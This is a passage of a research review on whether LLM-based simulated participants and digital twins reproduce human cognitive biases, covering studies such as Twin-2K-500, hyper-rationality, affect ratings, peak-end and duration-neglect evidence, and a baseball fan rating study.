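Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested in *Twin-2K-500* whether detailed information about real individuals produces more human-like biases. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions and took part in 16 bias experiments. The researchers then ran the same experiments on digital twins of the participants, using GPT-4.1-mini and withholding the participants' answers to those experiments. Peng and colleagues later used this dataset for their own twins.

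In the table below, "between" marks experiments that compared groups who saw different versions of a question, and "within" marks experiments where everyone answered the same questions.

| Experiment | Design | What the people did | What the twins did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Between | Took more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains | The same |
| Conjunction | Between | Thought a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | The same |
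| Relative savings | Between | Were more willing to travel for a discount that was a larger share of the price | The same |
| Myside bias | Between | Were readier to ban a German car in America than an American car in Germany | The same |
| Less is more | Between | Found a gamble more attractive when it included a possible loss | The same |
| Buying and selling prices | Between | Asked for more money to take on a risk than they would pay to remove it | The same |
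| Anchoring | Between | Gave estimates closer to a number they had just seen | The same for the height of a tree, but not for the number of African countries in the UN |
| Outcome bias | Between | Rated a doctor's decision to operate more highly if the operation succeeded | Rated it about equally either way |
| Sunk cost | Between | Planned more purchases if they had already spent money | Planned fewer |
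| Allais problem | Between | Changed their choice of lottery in a way that breaks a rule of rational choice | Always chose the safer lottery |
| Base rates | Between | Took account of how common a profession was, unlike people in the classic study | The same |
| False consensus | Within | Overestimated public support for their own opinions | The same |
| Denominator neglect | Within | Often preferred a larger tray with worse odds | The same |
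| Risks and benefits | Within | Judged riskier things less beneficial, for three items of four | Showed this for one item of four |
| Omission bias | Within | 45% refused a vaccine that was less deadly than the flu it prevented | 4% refused |
| Probability matching | Within | About 30% chose the best betting strategy | All chose it |

The human participants showed 15 biases, not counting the base-rate experiment. The twins reproduced eight of these in full and two in part. The simulation also succeeded in the base-rate experiment, because the twins behaved like their human counterparts, even though both differed from the textbook result. A researcher who compared the twins only with the original 1973 study would have counted this experiment as a failure.

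The failures seem to have several causes. The anchoring test about African countries failed because 98.8% of twins gave the correct number, 54, so they weren't uncertain enough for a misleading figure to sway them. In the probability matching test, participants bet repeatedly on an uncertain outcome. Most people mix their bets, even though they would win most often by always backing the likelier result. The twins always did this. The tests of outcome bias and omission bias both involve medicine, and Toubia and colleagues raise the possibility that twins trust doctors more than people do. If so, the same twins might show outcome bias when judging a football coach. Toubia and colleagues have no explanation for the reversed sunk-cost effect.

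Two of the effects that the twins failed to reproduce involve the past. Outcome bias is judging a past decision by how it turned out, and the sunk cost effect is letting past spending influence a choice it should no longer affect. A twin can therefore ignore how a story ended when people would not, but it might still follow the peak-end rule, since neither effect involves judging how an experience felt.

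The less-is-more effect has more in common with the cold-water experiment. In both, people prefer a plainly worse option, which is a gamble with a loss added in the first and a painful minute with more pain added in the second. The GPT-4.1-mini twins reproduced the less-is-more effect. Zhang and Ma (2026) ran the 16 experiments on six other models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, and the DeepSeek models did not show the effect. The six models each reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 human results, and all except DeepSeek V4-Flash reversed the sunk-cost effect.

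Changing how the model received the information made little difference. Toubia and colleagues tried summaries, different file formats, instructions to reason step by step, and some fine-tuning. Accuracy for individual answers stayed between 68% and 72%, compared with 59% for random guessing and 82% for people answering the same questions again two or more weeks later.

### Hyper-rationality

Several of these failures fit what Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality, the tendency of simulated participants to give more correct or consistent answers than people do. They found this and four other distortions in 19 new studies with 164 outcome measures, which compared people from the Twin-2K-500 sample with their digital twins. Their main model was GPT-4.1.

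Four of the distortions concern whom the twins resemble and which opinions they favour. The twins' answers stayed too close to those the model gives without any personal information, so they varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 measures. The twins also relied too heavily on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, and they leaned towards certain opinions, such as trust in other people and in technology.

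The twins were hyper-rational in both knowledge and choice. On questions with correct answers, they tended to display perfect knowledge. They showed better quantitative intuition than people and were more likely to choose online content strategically, to influence what a platform would recommend to them later. As would be expected of shoppers with fixed preferences, they also failed to reproduce two well-known effects of adding a third option to a choice between two products. One of the original products gains buyers when the new option is a clearly inferior version of it (the attraction effect) or makes it the middle option (the compromise effect).

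The problem remained even though each twin's prompt included its counterpart's answers to 85 questions testing cognitive abilities, including the wrong ones. Peng and colleagues compare the result to the "curse of knowledge" in people, who find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know.

In one exception, the twins showed no default effect (a preference for the preselected option) in a new experiment but a strong one in a classic experiment, probably because the model had been trained on the published result. In the cold-water experiment, a hyper-rational participant would choose the trial with less total pain, while one that had memorised the published result would choose the longer trial. A mixture of these answers could come close to the two-thirds of people who chose the longer trial, even if no simulated participant judged the experience as a person would.

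The twins' average answers differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would give an equally accurate average. Adding more twins doesn't reduce this error, because the twins share it.

### Does richer information remove the distortions?

More recent results are better for most of these distortions. In a study of 1,052 Americans, Park and colleagues measured eight distortions in simulations running on Claude Opus 5.5. They compared prompts containing only demographic facts with prompts containing a two-hour interview and survey answers. The richer prompts reduced seven of the eight distortions by 46% to 64%. For example, the spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the spread among people.

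Peng and colleagues found that twins resembled the generic model more than they resembled their human counterparts. Park and colleagues found the reverse. Their simulations built from a person's interview and survey agreed with that person's answers 73% of the time, and with the answers of a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time. The two studies used different models and questions, so it is hard to say why their results differed. Park and colleagues mainly tested attitudes, and interviews often contain clues about those.

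The exception was hyper-rationality, which Park and colleagues measured in five economic games with real money as how far choices leaned towards the one that would earn the most. Simulations given demographic facts scored 0.042 and those given the interview and survey scored 0.043, while people scored 0.013. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' data reduced most distortions further but not this one. The fine-tuned model gave away too much money instead of keeping too much.

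This finding covers only one kind of rationality. Keeping most of the money in a game is selfish but not necessarily more logical. The games don't show, for example, whether an interview would restore the attraction effect or lead a twin to neglect duration.

Experimental effects also remained too large when the simulations had richer information. In five published experiments, the simulations typically exaggerated the human effect by a factor of 8.2 with demographic facts and 4.9 with the interview and survey. They ranked the effects nearly correctly, with a correlation of 0.92, though five experiments is a small sample. In one experiment, people showed almost no effect, but demographic prompts produced a significant one. Prompts with only survey answers produced a significant effect in the opposite direction, and prompts with the interview produced none. Interviews may therefore prevent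 some false effects, but this is a single case.

### Money illusion and choices in conversation

Two other studies tested particular biases on several models from 2025. Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025), in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, examined the tendency to judge money by its face value and ignore inflation. They gave six models twelve scenarios from a 1997 study, ten times each. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek's V3.2.

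In one scenario, Ann gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation and Barbara gets a 5% raise in a year with 4% inflation. Ann is better off in economic terms, and 98% of the models' answers and 71% of people's were correct. In another, three people sell their houses after different rates of inflation. Only one makes a profit after adjusting for inflation, and 98% of the models' answers ranked that seller first, compared with 37% of people's.

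Ciganovic and colleagues conclude that the models' answers were closer to people's on more subjective questions. Barbara was named as the happier woman in 53% of the models' answers and 64% of people's. In a scenario about morale at two companies, the most common answer from both models and people was that the company with the smaller nominal raises would have trouble.

But the evidence for this is mixed. A split of 53% to 47% is close to chance. When asked which woman was more likely to leave her job, 65% of people chose Ann, while 82% of the models' answers named Barbara. One scenario also asks about a feeling that depends on the past. A person bought a bottle of wine for $20 that is now worth $75, and participants choose how much drinking it feels like it costs. People spread their answers across five options, and only 20% chose $75, the answer an economist would give. The models chose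 it 97% of the time. This is only one question, but it suggests that asking about feelings is not enough to make a model answer like a person.

Ciganovic and colleagues gave the models no persona, so their results describe default answers, and a simulated participant might respond differently. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) asked models to answer as particular people. They studied 1,648 people who made a choice while talking to a chatbot. Three of the six choice problems tested framing, and three tested status quo bias. Before choosing, each person had either an easy conversation or one that demanded arithmetic and memory. The six problems and two kinds of conversation gave twelve tests, and people showed a clear bias in six of them. The models received each person's demographic details and conversation,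 then predicted that person's choice.

In nine of the twelve tests, GPT-4.1 with a neutral instruction matched people on whether there was a bias. With the same instruction, GPT-4.1-mini matched them in ten and GPT-5 in only four. A model that showed a bias in every test would have matched people in six.

Even GPT-4.1 often got the size of a bias wrong. In a problem about academic jobs, status quo bias measured 0.46 to 0.58 in people and about 2.8 in GPT-4.1, on a scale with a maximum of 3.14. Its predictions also depended little on what participants had said, since accuracy hardly changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies in the conversation with random text.

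Instructing GPT-4.1 to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" reduced the number of tests in which it matched human results from nine to seven. With this instruction, it showed a bias in five of the six tests where people had shown none. Similarly, if a researcher told simulated participants to remember the peak and the end, the result would mainly show that the model follows instructions.

### Why an average does not predict an untested bias

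The 73–81% replication rate for main effects is not the chance that simulated participants will show duration neglect, because duration neglect is not a random draw from the same pool of experiments. Cui and colleagues excluded longitudinal studies and those that asked people to report on real experiences, reasoning that a model has no personal experiences to draw on. Most of the evidence on how people judge the past comes from studies in which participants lived through something and then looked back on it. Experiments in which people read a stranger's discomfort ratings are closer to the ones Cui and colleagues included.

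Results also vary with the model and the exact problem, which an average hides. The preference for a smaller or worse option was very large in GPT-3.5, present in the GPT-4.1-mini twins and absent in DeepSeek's models, although the experiments differed in detail. Pilli and Nallur's participants showed status quo bias when choosing a job or dividing a budget, but not when choosing an investment. Reproducing one version of a bias is therefore only limited evidence that a simulation will reproduce another version of it.

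Replication rates also don't measure effect size. In the colonoscopy trial, a milder ending improved patients' memories of the procedure by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If a simulation exaggerated this effect by the factor of 4.9 that Park and colleagues found, the improvement would be about one standard deviation, and the simulation would still count as a successful replication. A cold-water simulation in which every participant chose the longer trial would also count as successful.

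The exceptions to the peak-end rule may be harder to reproduce than the rule itself. For example, people showed no peak-end effect for small gifts. Cui and colleagues' models produced significant effects in most cases where people had shown none, so a simulation could reproduce the cold-water result and still wrongly find that adding a lollipop to a chocolate bar makes people less happy with the gift.

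Rosy retrospection is a difference between two ratings that the same person gives at different times, and none of the 16 twin experiments makes that comparison. Even the "within" experiments compare answers that a person gives in the present, so they offer little guidance on whether a simulated traveller would think better of a trip after coming home.

The largest tests did not use the strongest models now available. Cui and colleagues' 156 experiments used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all released by the end of 2024. For the 16 twin experiments, Zhang and Ma used the newest models, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues used the more recent Claude Opus 5.5, but only on five experiments and five games.

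Stronger models could do better on the full sets of experiments, but a model's skill at other tasks is a poor guide to whether it will judge a painful experience as a person would. GPT-5 matched people less well than GPT-4.1 did in conversation, and Park and colleagues found that with demographic prompts, the older GPT-4o preserved the variety of people's answers better than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

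## Has anyone found peak-end, duration neglect or rosy retrospection in simulated people?

No published study appears to have tested the peak-end rule, duration neglect or rosy retrospection in simulated participants and compared the results with matched human data. The cold-water trials, the short films, the colonoscopy trial and the holiday diaries do not seem to have been repeated with simulated people. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that measured related things, such as a model's reported happiness during a game or its guess about which of two events felt longer.

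A researcher could easily test the peak-end rule and duration neglect directly by giving simulated participants the lists of discomfort ratings that Varey and Kahneman gave to volunteers, then comparing the two sets of judgments. Rosy retrospection takes more work to test because the same simulated participant has to rate an event both during and after it, and human participants have to do the same for comparison. Asking a model to look back on its own conversations with users would not show whether simulated people have these biases, because the model is not simulating anyone and there are no human answers to compare with its own.

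### What the large bias benchmarks cover

The large benchmarks of cognitive bias do little to fill this gap. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ranked 188 biases by how many publications mention them in connection with management. They tested 20 models for 30 biases from the top of the list, skipping three for which they found no procedure that would work on a language model. All 30 appeared in at least some of the models. But this ranking favours biases in business decisions, so biases about remembered pain or holidays probably had little chance of ranking high.

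In these tests, a model makes the same decision in two versions of a scenario that differ in one detail. For example, it plays a marketing manager who decides what share of a budget to spend on a new product, and one version begins with the question of whether the share will be more than 87%. This format would suit the peak-end rule, because the two versions could describe episodes with different endings, but not rosy retrospection, which requires a rating made during the event.

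*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers more models but fewer biases. It tests 45 models for eight biases, using 220 scenarios about judgment and decisions written by psychologists. Both benchmarks measure how susceptible models are to bias, but not whether they are as biased as people. Toubia and colleagues ran 16 experiments on people and their digital twins, which allow that comparison, but none of them concerns peak-end, duration neglect or rosy retrospection.

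### Ratings of feelings as they happen

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, ran, in effect, half of a direct test. They gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a game of 90 rounds. In each round, the model chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely results, then saw the outcome. Every two or three rounds, it rated how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 100. Each model played 30 times and was compared with 747 people who had played a visual version of the game.

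Wang and colleagues fitted the ratings with a formula in which past rounds fade:

happiness at round *t* = *b* + Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) *x*ⱼ, summed over every round *j* up to *t*.

Here *b* is a baseline and *x*ⱼ is the effect of round *j*, which depends on any guaranteed reward, the expected value of any gamble, and how far the gamble's result was above or below that value. The number *γ* sets how quickly the effect fades. A round from three rounds ago counts one-eighth as much as the latest one if *γ* is 0.5, and about half as much if *γ* is 0.8.

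GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had values of *γ* similar to people's, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had higher ones, so their happiness depended on a longer stretch of the past. All four models also had a higher baseline than people.

Wang and colleagues did not ask the players afterwards how happy they had been during the game as a whole. That question would have allowed a comparison of the models' retrospective evaluations with their ratings during the game, and of both with people's. The results suggest two difficulties with such a test. If a model's last rating already reflects much of the game, the effect of the ending on its retrospective rating will be hard to separate from the effect of the average. And if a model reports high happiness throughout, its retrospective rating has less room to be higher.

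Moment ratings also depend on how a researcher collects them. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. These are ratings of expected feelings, not remembered ones. Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the amounts in three ways: in a separate prompt for each amount, one after another with their earlier ratings in view, or all in one prompt.

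The rated strength of feeling grew with the amount raised to a power. With separate prompts, the power was about 0.2, so doubling the amount made the feeling only about 15% stronger. The power was between 0.34 and 0.56 when the models could see their earlier ratings. When they rated everything together, it was close to 1, so doubling the amount nearly doubled the feeling.

This matters because testing the peak-end rule requires ratings with a clear peak. A simulated participant who rates each moment in a separate prompt may give a mild pleasure and a great one nearly the same score, but could show a clear peak when rating all the moments together. People in the film and cold-water experiments rated their feelings in sequence, so the closest match is probably a prompt that includes the participant's earlier ratings.

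Marks and Vollberg also compared the models' feeling ratings with their choices between a gamble and a sure amount. Eight of nine commercially trained or similarly post-trained models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, while people in an earlier experiment with the same task had rated them about equally. This difference largely disappeared in the models' choices, where losses counted 0.88 to 1.59 times as much as gains, compared with about twice as much in published human estimates. The feeling ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the sums of money did.

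In the cold-water experiment, the students whose pain eased most were the most likely to choose the longer trial. If a model's choices are only weakly related to its ratings, a simulated participant might report the right pattern of pain but choose for some other reason. A test should therefore record both the pain ratings and the choice.

In a master's thesis, *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations*, Uno (2024) tested the peak-end rule using moment ratings generated by a language model, but the retrospective evaluations came from real people. After recorded two-person conversations, the speakers answered questions about the situation, such as whether their interests conflicted. They had given no ratings while talking, so the model estimated those from each utterance. Uno found no peak-end pattern on any of the questionnaire's five dimensions.

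Uno suspects that the model's estimates were inaccurate. The questions may also be a poor fit for the peak-end rule, since a conflict of interest is not a pleasure or a pain. Either way, the result is mainly a reason not to use a model to estimate moment-by-moment ratings that nobody collected.

### The pull of the latest outcome

An end effect requires giving extra weight to what happened last. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) found that two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did this far more than people when learning from experience. The models and 110 people played games of 100 rounds. In each round they chose between two options without knowing the odds, then saw what both options had paid.

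In one game, option A always gave 0 points. Option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points the other 10%, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round. People still chose B in 71% of rounds, and the models did so in 74% to 90%, depending on the model and on how it received the history of the game. Another game reversed the gains and losses, which made B slightly better than A. People then chose B in only 28% of rounds, and the models in 14% to 49%. In both games, people and models behaved as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was.

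People and the models reacted very differently from round to round, which the averages don't show. The rule "choose whatever paid more last time" matched 67% of people's choices and between 78% and 91% of the models'. Choosing the option with the best average so far matched people's choices almost as often, at 65%. After a rare large loss from B, the models mostly avoided B for one round and then went back to it. People reacted least three rounds after the loss, then became more wary of B in later rounds.

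A simulated participant that almost ignores everything except the ending would prefer the cold-water trial with the milder ending, which could look like a peak-end effect. A researcher could detect this by including episodes with the same ending but different peaks, which people should judge differently.

The evidence is indirect, because choosing what to do next is a different task from judging how something went, and acting on the latest result can make sense when conditions change. But the models gave extra weight to the latest round even when every prompt listed the entire history, so simulated participants who read about a whole episode may not weigh it evenly either.

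In the gambling game that Wang and colleagues used, the happiness ratings of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 depended on events further back than people's did, so the finding above doesn't establish that models generally forget the past too quickly. The studies differ in their models, games and measures, any of which could explain the contrast.

### How long an event felt

In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) wrote pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked 60 people and 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which event felt longer. In one pair, a woman spends the evening either lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan or doing household tasks such as polishing silverware. When asked which event in pairs like this felt longer to the character, people chose the emptier one 70% of the time and the models chose it 84%.

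The stories covered five known illusions of time, and participants judged the stories both from the character's point of view and as readers, which made ten comparisons. People showed the expected effect in seven, and the models' answers went in the same direction in all seven. But on average, the models chose the expected answer 17 percentage points more often than people did. Most of the effects remained when Bao and Srikumar removed the words that named or evaluated the difference between the stories.

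The models predicted the direction of the effect correctly but not its size, as in many of the classic bias experiments. The paired events were equally long, so the study does not test duration neglect. A model could judge felt time exactly as people do and still rate a painful episode by adding up the pain from each minute.

The study is more useful as a template for testing duration neglect directly. It shows that people make systematic judgments about experienced time from a few lines of text, so a researcher could write stories that differ only in how long an event lasts and ask both people and models how unpleasant each event was.

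### Remembering choices and feelings

The bias closest to rosy retrospection that anyone has tested in models is choice-supportive bias, the tendency to remember an option as better because one chose it. For example, a person who rented one of two flats may later remember it as being on a quiet street when it was the other flat that was. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models for this bias in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, using memory and evaluation tasks they adapted from human studies. They also tested 284 people.

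The models sometimes attributed features to the options, or evaluated them, in ways that favoured their earlier choices. This could happen even when a model showed no visible sign of inventing something outside its context. The bias varied greatly with the prompt's wording and with how much earlier context the model kept. It was stronger when the context suggested that the model was in control, and it may be weaker in larger models.

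Rosy retrospection and choice-supportive bias both make part of the past look better, and the travellers in Mitchell and colleagues' study had mostly chosen their trips. But choice-supportive bias is a difference between the chosen and rejected options, whereas rosy retrospection is a difference between memory and experience. A woman may remember her holiday as duller than it felt and still think it better than the one she turned down. Zhuang and colleagues' results therefore make rosy retrospection in simulated people somewhat more plausible, but they don't show that it occurs.

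A feeling can also change in simulated memory without becoming more pleasant. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, stored 8,030 short texts with emotion labels and asked 1,103 questions about particular events. A search by factual content found the right event for 72% of the questions and the right emotion for 81%. The emotion was right more often because the search sometimes returned the wrong event with the right emotion label.

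In another version, the system worked out the emotion from the retrieved text instead of using the stored label. This turned 207 of 897 correct labels into wrong ones and corrected only 13 of 206 wrong ones. Rosy retrospection would require such errors to lean towards pleasant feelings, but the measures Xie and colleagues used count errors without recording their direction. The memory of the original generative agents has no built-in bias towards pleasant events, since, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it gives equal priority to praise and criticism that are equally recent, relevant and important.

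In another experiment, *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated and real customers talked with a shopping assistant and then evaluated the conversation. The simulated customers completed tasks about as often as the real ones and took a similar number of turns, but the real customers reported more satisfaction and trust. Without ratings made during the conversations, we can't tell whether the real customers enjoyed them more or only remembered them more kindly.

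### Ten thousand baseball fans

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) uses much more human data than any of these studies and connects its results to the peak-end rule. In the spring of 2025, about 10,000 people who had been to a game of one of five Major League Baseball teams rated their overall experience from 0 to 10. The survey then showed them their number and asked why they had chosen it. GPT-4.1 estimated the number from the written answer alone, so it was in effect a digital twin built from a single comment.

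The estimate was within one point of the fan's rating 67% of the time and exactly right 36% of the time. On average it was 0.96 points too low. The size and direction of the error depended on what the fan had said.

| Fan's own rating | Number of fans | Estimates within one point | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 714 | 63% | +1.2 |
| 3–6 | 1,736 | 49% | −1.2 |
| 7–8 | 3,027 | 54% | −1.6 |
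| 9–10 | 4,951 | 83% | −0.8 |

*The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), by the same authors, tried to improve the estimates by changing the model's instructions. The model was told to rely on an explicit overall verdict if there was one, otherwise to weigh the good against the bad, and not to mark down a strongly positive comment for a minor complaint. With these instructions, GPT-4.1 came within one point 69% of the time and was 0.83 points too low on average. The newer GPT-5.2 did slightly worse, at 67% and 1.09 points too low.

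In the best version, 86% of the estimates that missed by two points or more were too low. The top of the scale does not explain this, even though half the fans gave a 9 or a 10, which no estimate could exceed by two points. Among fans who answered 2 to 8, where misses that large were possible in both directions, about nine in ten of them were still too low.

### Does the peak-end rule explain the low guesses?

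Hong and colleagues argue that fans' comments and ratings come from different mental processes. Fans write about incidents that stood out, such as a long queue, but their rating is an overall judgment influenced by the best moments, the ending and their present mood. A fan may wait forty minutes for a hot dog, see her team win in the last inning, write about the wait and still give the day a 9. The model gets her comment about the queue but no information about how little the wait mattered to her.

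This is a reasonable account of why a comment and a rating can differ, but the peak-end part is much less well supported. The fans did not rate individual moments, so nobody knows which moment was the most intense for any of them or how they felt at the end. The study uses the peak-end rule from earlier literature as an explanation and does not measure it.

The rule also doesn't predict that the estimates will be too low. A bad peak counts as much as a good one, so a dreadful incident should lower the fan's own rating too. One fan wrote about being accused of stealing and threatened by security, and still gave the day a 9. The model estimated 1. Another arrived two hours early for a free jersey, had the wrong kind of ticket and went without, but gave the day a 10. The model estimated 3. In both cases the worst moment lowered the model's estimate more than the fan's rating. The peak-end rule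 fits these ratings only if something even more intense and much more pleasant also happened to each fan, and they left it out.

The survey does allow a rough test of whether the ending had extra weight. Fans rated seven parts of their visit, and for those who drove, the last part was getting out of the car park. Of the seven ratings, the exit rating had the weakest correlation with the overall rating, 0.28, compared with 0.57 for the staff and 0.53 for the food stands. If fans gave special weight to the exit and the model didn't account for this, the model's error should correlate with the exit rating. The error's correlation with each of the seven ratings was close to zero.

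This counts against a strong end effect, though not decisively, because many fans may feel that the day ends with the final out. Both the peak and the end would then come from the game, and the model had no information about the score unless the fan mentioned it.

### Other explanations for the low guesses

Models may have learned from online reviews to be too negative. Harsh words usually go with low ratings in reviews, and a model trained on many of them may apply this pattern to fans who complain about the parking but still had a good day. Hong and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation and see their revised instructions as correcting for it. The instructions reduced the 0.96-point error by 0.13 points, or about a seventh.

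The pattern of improvement only weakly supports this interpretation. Advice to weigh the good against the bad should help most with comments that contain both, but the share of estimates within one point stayed at 68% for comments with both positive and negative words. The small overall gain doesn't show that learned negativity is unimportant either, because a sentence of advice may do little to change a tendency learned in training. Comparing different models gives better evidence. When given the same comments and instructions, their average errors ranged from −0.83 to −1.18, and this difference must come from the models.

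In the shopping experiment, however, models that judged the conversations from outside rated customers' satisfaction higher than human raters did. So if learned negativity lowers the baseball estimates, it may mainly affect estimates based on texts full of complaints.

A simpler explanation, which needs no special theory of memory, is that the survey asked fans to justify a number they had just chosen. Someone who gave an 8 may explain why they didn't give a 10, while someone who gave a 10 has no missing points to explain. This would produce the largest errors among fans who gave a 7 or an 8, which is where they occurred. A survey could test this by asking half the fans to describe their day before they rate it.

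Missing information alone also can't explain the direction of the errors. A reader who doesn't know how much a queue mattered to a fan will often be wrong, but the errors will go in both directions if the reader knows that most fans enjoy themselves and then write about what went wrong. The model lacked this information about the survey. When it estimated a 6, the fans' average rating was 7.4. Hong and colleagues note that a statistical adjustment could correct this kind of error, which would remove the average bias without giving the model any information about peaks or endings.

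The last possibility is that the fans' ratings are too high. Fans may be generous to a team they love, or reluctant to admit that an expensive day was mediocre. One fan gave a 10 while rating the game itself, a defeat, a 2. Hong and colleagues think inflation is less likely because it should raise all ratings equally, but the gap varies. That argument is not strong. Fans who would have given a 10 anyway cannot go any higher, so inflation would also leave a smaller gap at the top.

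Inflated ratings might be a form of rosy retrospection, if the fans enjoyed the day less while it was happening. In that case, a model that estimated ratings from the incidents alone would fail to reproduce a human bias. But each fan gave only one rating, after the game, so we can't distinguish a rosy memory from loyalty or politeness.

All three authors work at Dimension Labs, a company that sells this kind of text analysis, and they ran the study on its platform. They recommend treating the gap between comment and rating as useful information about customers, which suits the company better than concluding that its estimates are a point too low. This is a reason to have someone else test the explanation, but not to doubt the figures, many of which are unflattering.

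Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal test and suggest rewriting comments to make the incidents more or less prominent. That would show how the model responds to complaints, but not how fans form their verdicts. Asking people to guess the ratings from the same comments would help more. If they also guessed a point too low, the error would come mostly from what fans write. Otherwise, it would come mostly from the model.

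A researcher could test the peak-end rule itself by adding the results of the games, a next step that Hong and colleagues also propose. A win should lift the fans' mood and their ratings no matter when it became certain. If endings carry extra weight, a win in the last inning should lift the ratings further above the model's estimates than an equally narrow win settled early. Excitement could produce the same difference, so ideally the researcher would also ask some of the fans how they felt during the game.

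## What in a simulation could produce or remove these biases?

Without direct tests of how simulated participants judge the past, the best guide is how a simulation works. In people, the biases come from attention and memory. A simulated participant has a trained model, a prompt and sometimes a store of written memories, any of which could create a similar bias, exaggerate it or remove it. The table lists the main possibilities, which are mostly inferred because experiments have tested only parts of these mechanisms.

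| Mechanism | Peak | End | Duration | Rosiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying published findings | Extra weight | Extra weight | Neglected | Possible |
| Adding up a full record | No extra weight | No extra weight | Counts in full | None |
| Averaging a full record | No extra weight | No extra weight | Neglected if feelings stay the same | None |
| Retrieving a few memories | Extra weight | Extra weight for a few weeks | Mostly neglected | None built in |
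| Favouring negative memories | Extra weight, most for bad peaks | As above | Mostly neglected | Reversed |
| Summarising old memories | Weakened | Stronger if recent events stay unsummarised | Neglected if the summary omits it | For bad episodes only |

### Copying from text

Language models train on psychology papers, textbooks and advice columns, many of which describe the peak-end rule. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily models adopt a human tendency after reading about it. They ran four studies on GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, with 100 separate runs of each model in each condition.

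The first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. The prompt said that people prefer one of them, for example that they would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount of one currency. When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5% of runs took it if it came in the currency people preferred but not otherwise. When the sure amount was 5, 17% of runs still followed people's preference, even though this meant giving up half the money.

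In the second study, people were reported to prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the two currencies equally would do the same, so the choices were not evidence of taste. The models still favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and in every run GPT-4o treated the choices as evidence that people liked it better.

The third study concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The prompt described an invented experiment in which people accepted or refused coin tosses that could win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In one version, most people refused a toss that could lose them $5, while in the other, most accepted even one that could lose them $6. The models then faced the same tosses. Qwen gave losses 1.74 times the weight of gains after the first version and about 0.93 times after the second. For GPT-4o, the figures were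 about 1.24 and 1.07. The size of the invented experiment, 10,583 participants or 43, made almost no difference.

The last study used three real meta-analyses that treat loss aversion as a bias and disagree about its size. When given the abstract with the highest estimate, 1.96, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains. The ratio was 1.04 with the abstract that had the lowest estimate, 1.07, and 1.09 with no abstract. The full papers had a similar but weaker effect. Qwen's answers moved much less, from 1.05 to 1.17.

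The last result partly reflects obedience, since the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. All four studies also put the description directly in the prompt, so they can't show how strongly a model follows a finding it saw once in training, among an enormous number of other texts. And when GPT-4o answered for all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time, the reported behaviour affected its answers only where gain and loss were equal, so that following it didn't lower the expected payoff.

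The studies suggest that calling the peak-end rule a bias will not stop a model from following it, and many texts don't call it one. *Alignment in Time* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, presents the rule as established and proposes to concentrate computing effort on bad moments and endings. Such short statements leave little room for exceptions such as small gifts or holidays. A model that learned the rule from them would probably apply it too widely, and too uniformly in scenarios that resemble the famous experiments.

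Fame doesn't guarantee copying, though. The sunk-cost effect is at least as well known as the peak-end rule, and digital twins reversed it.

A model could also absorb these biases even if its training data included no psychology research. People usually write about an experience after it is over. In reviews, memoirs and holiday posts, they dwell on the best and worst moments and on how things turned out, and they skip most of the dull hours. If a model simulating a cyclist rates the third day of a tour in the style of a travel blog, that rating will already be as favorable as a later memory. The dip that Mitchell and colleagues found during real trips would disappear, and so would rosy retrospection, because the cyclist would not remember the day as better than they rated it at the time.

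### Reading the whole record

A simulated participant usually still has the full description of an episode in its prompt when asked about it. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) compared human and model memory in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, giving ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat a list of just under seven digits on average, while every model could repeat twenty.

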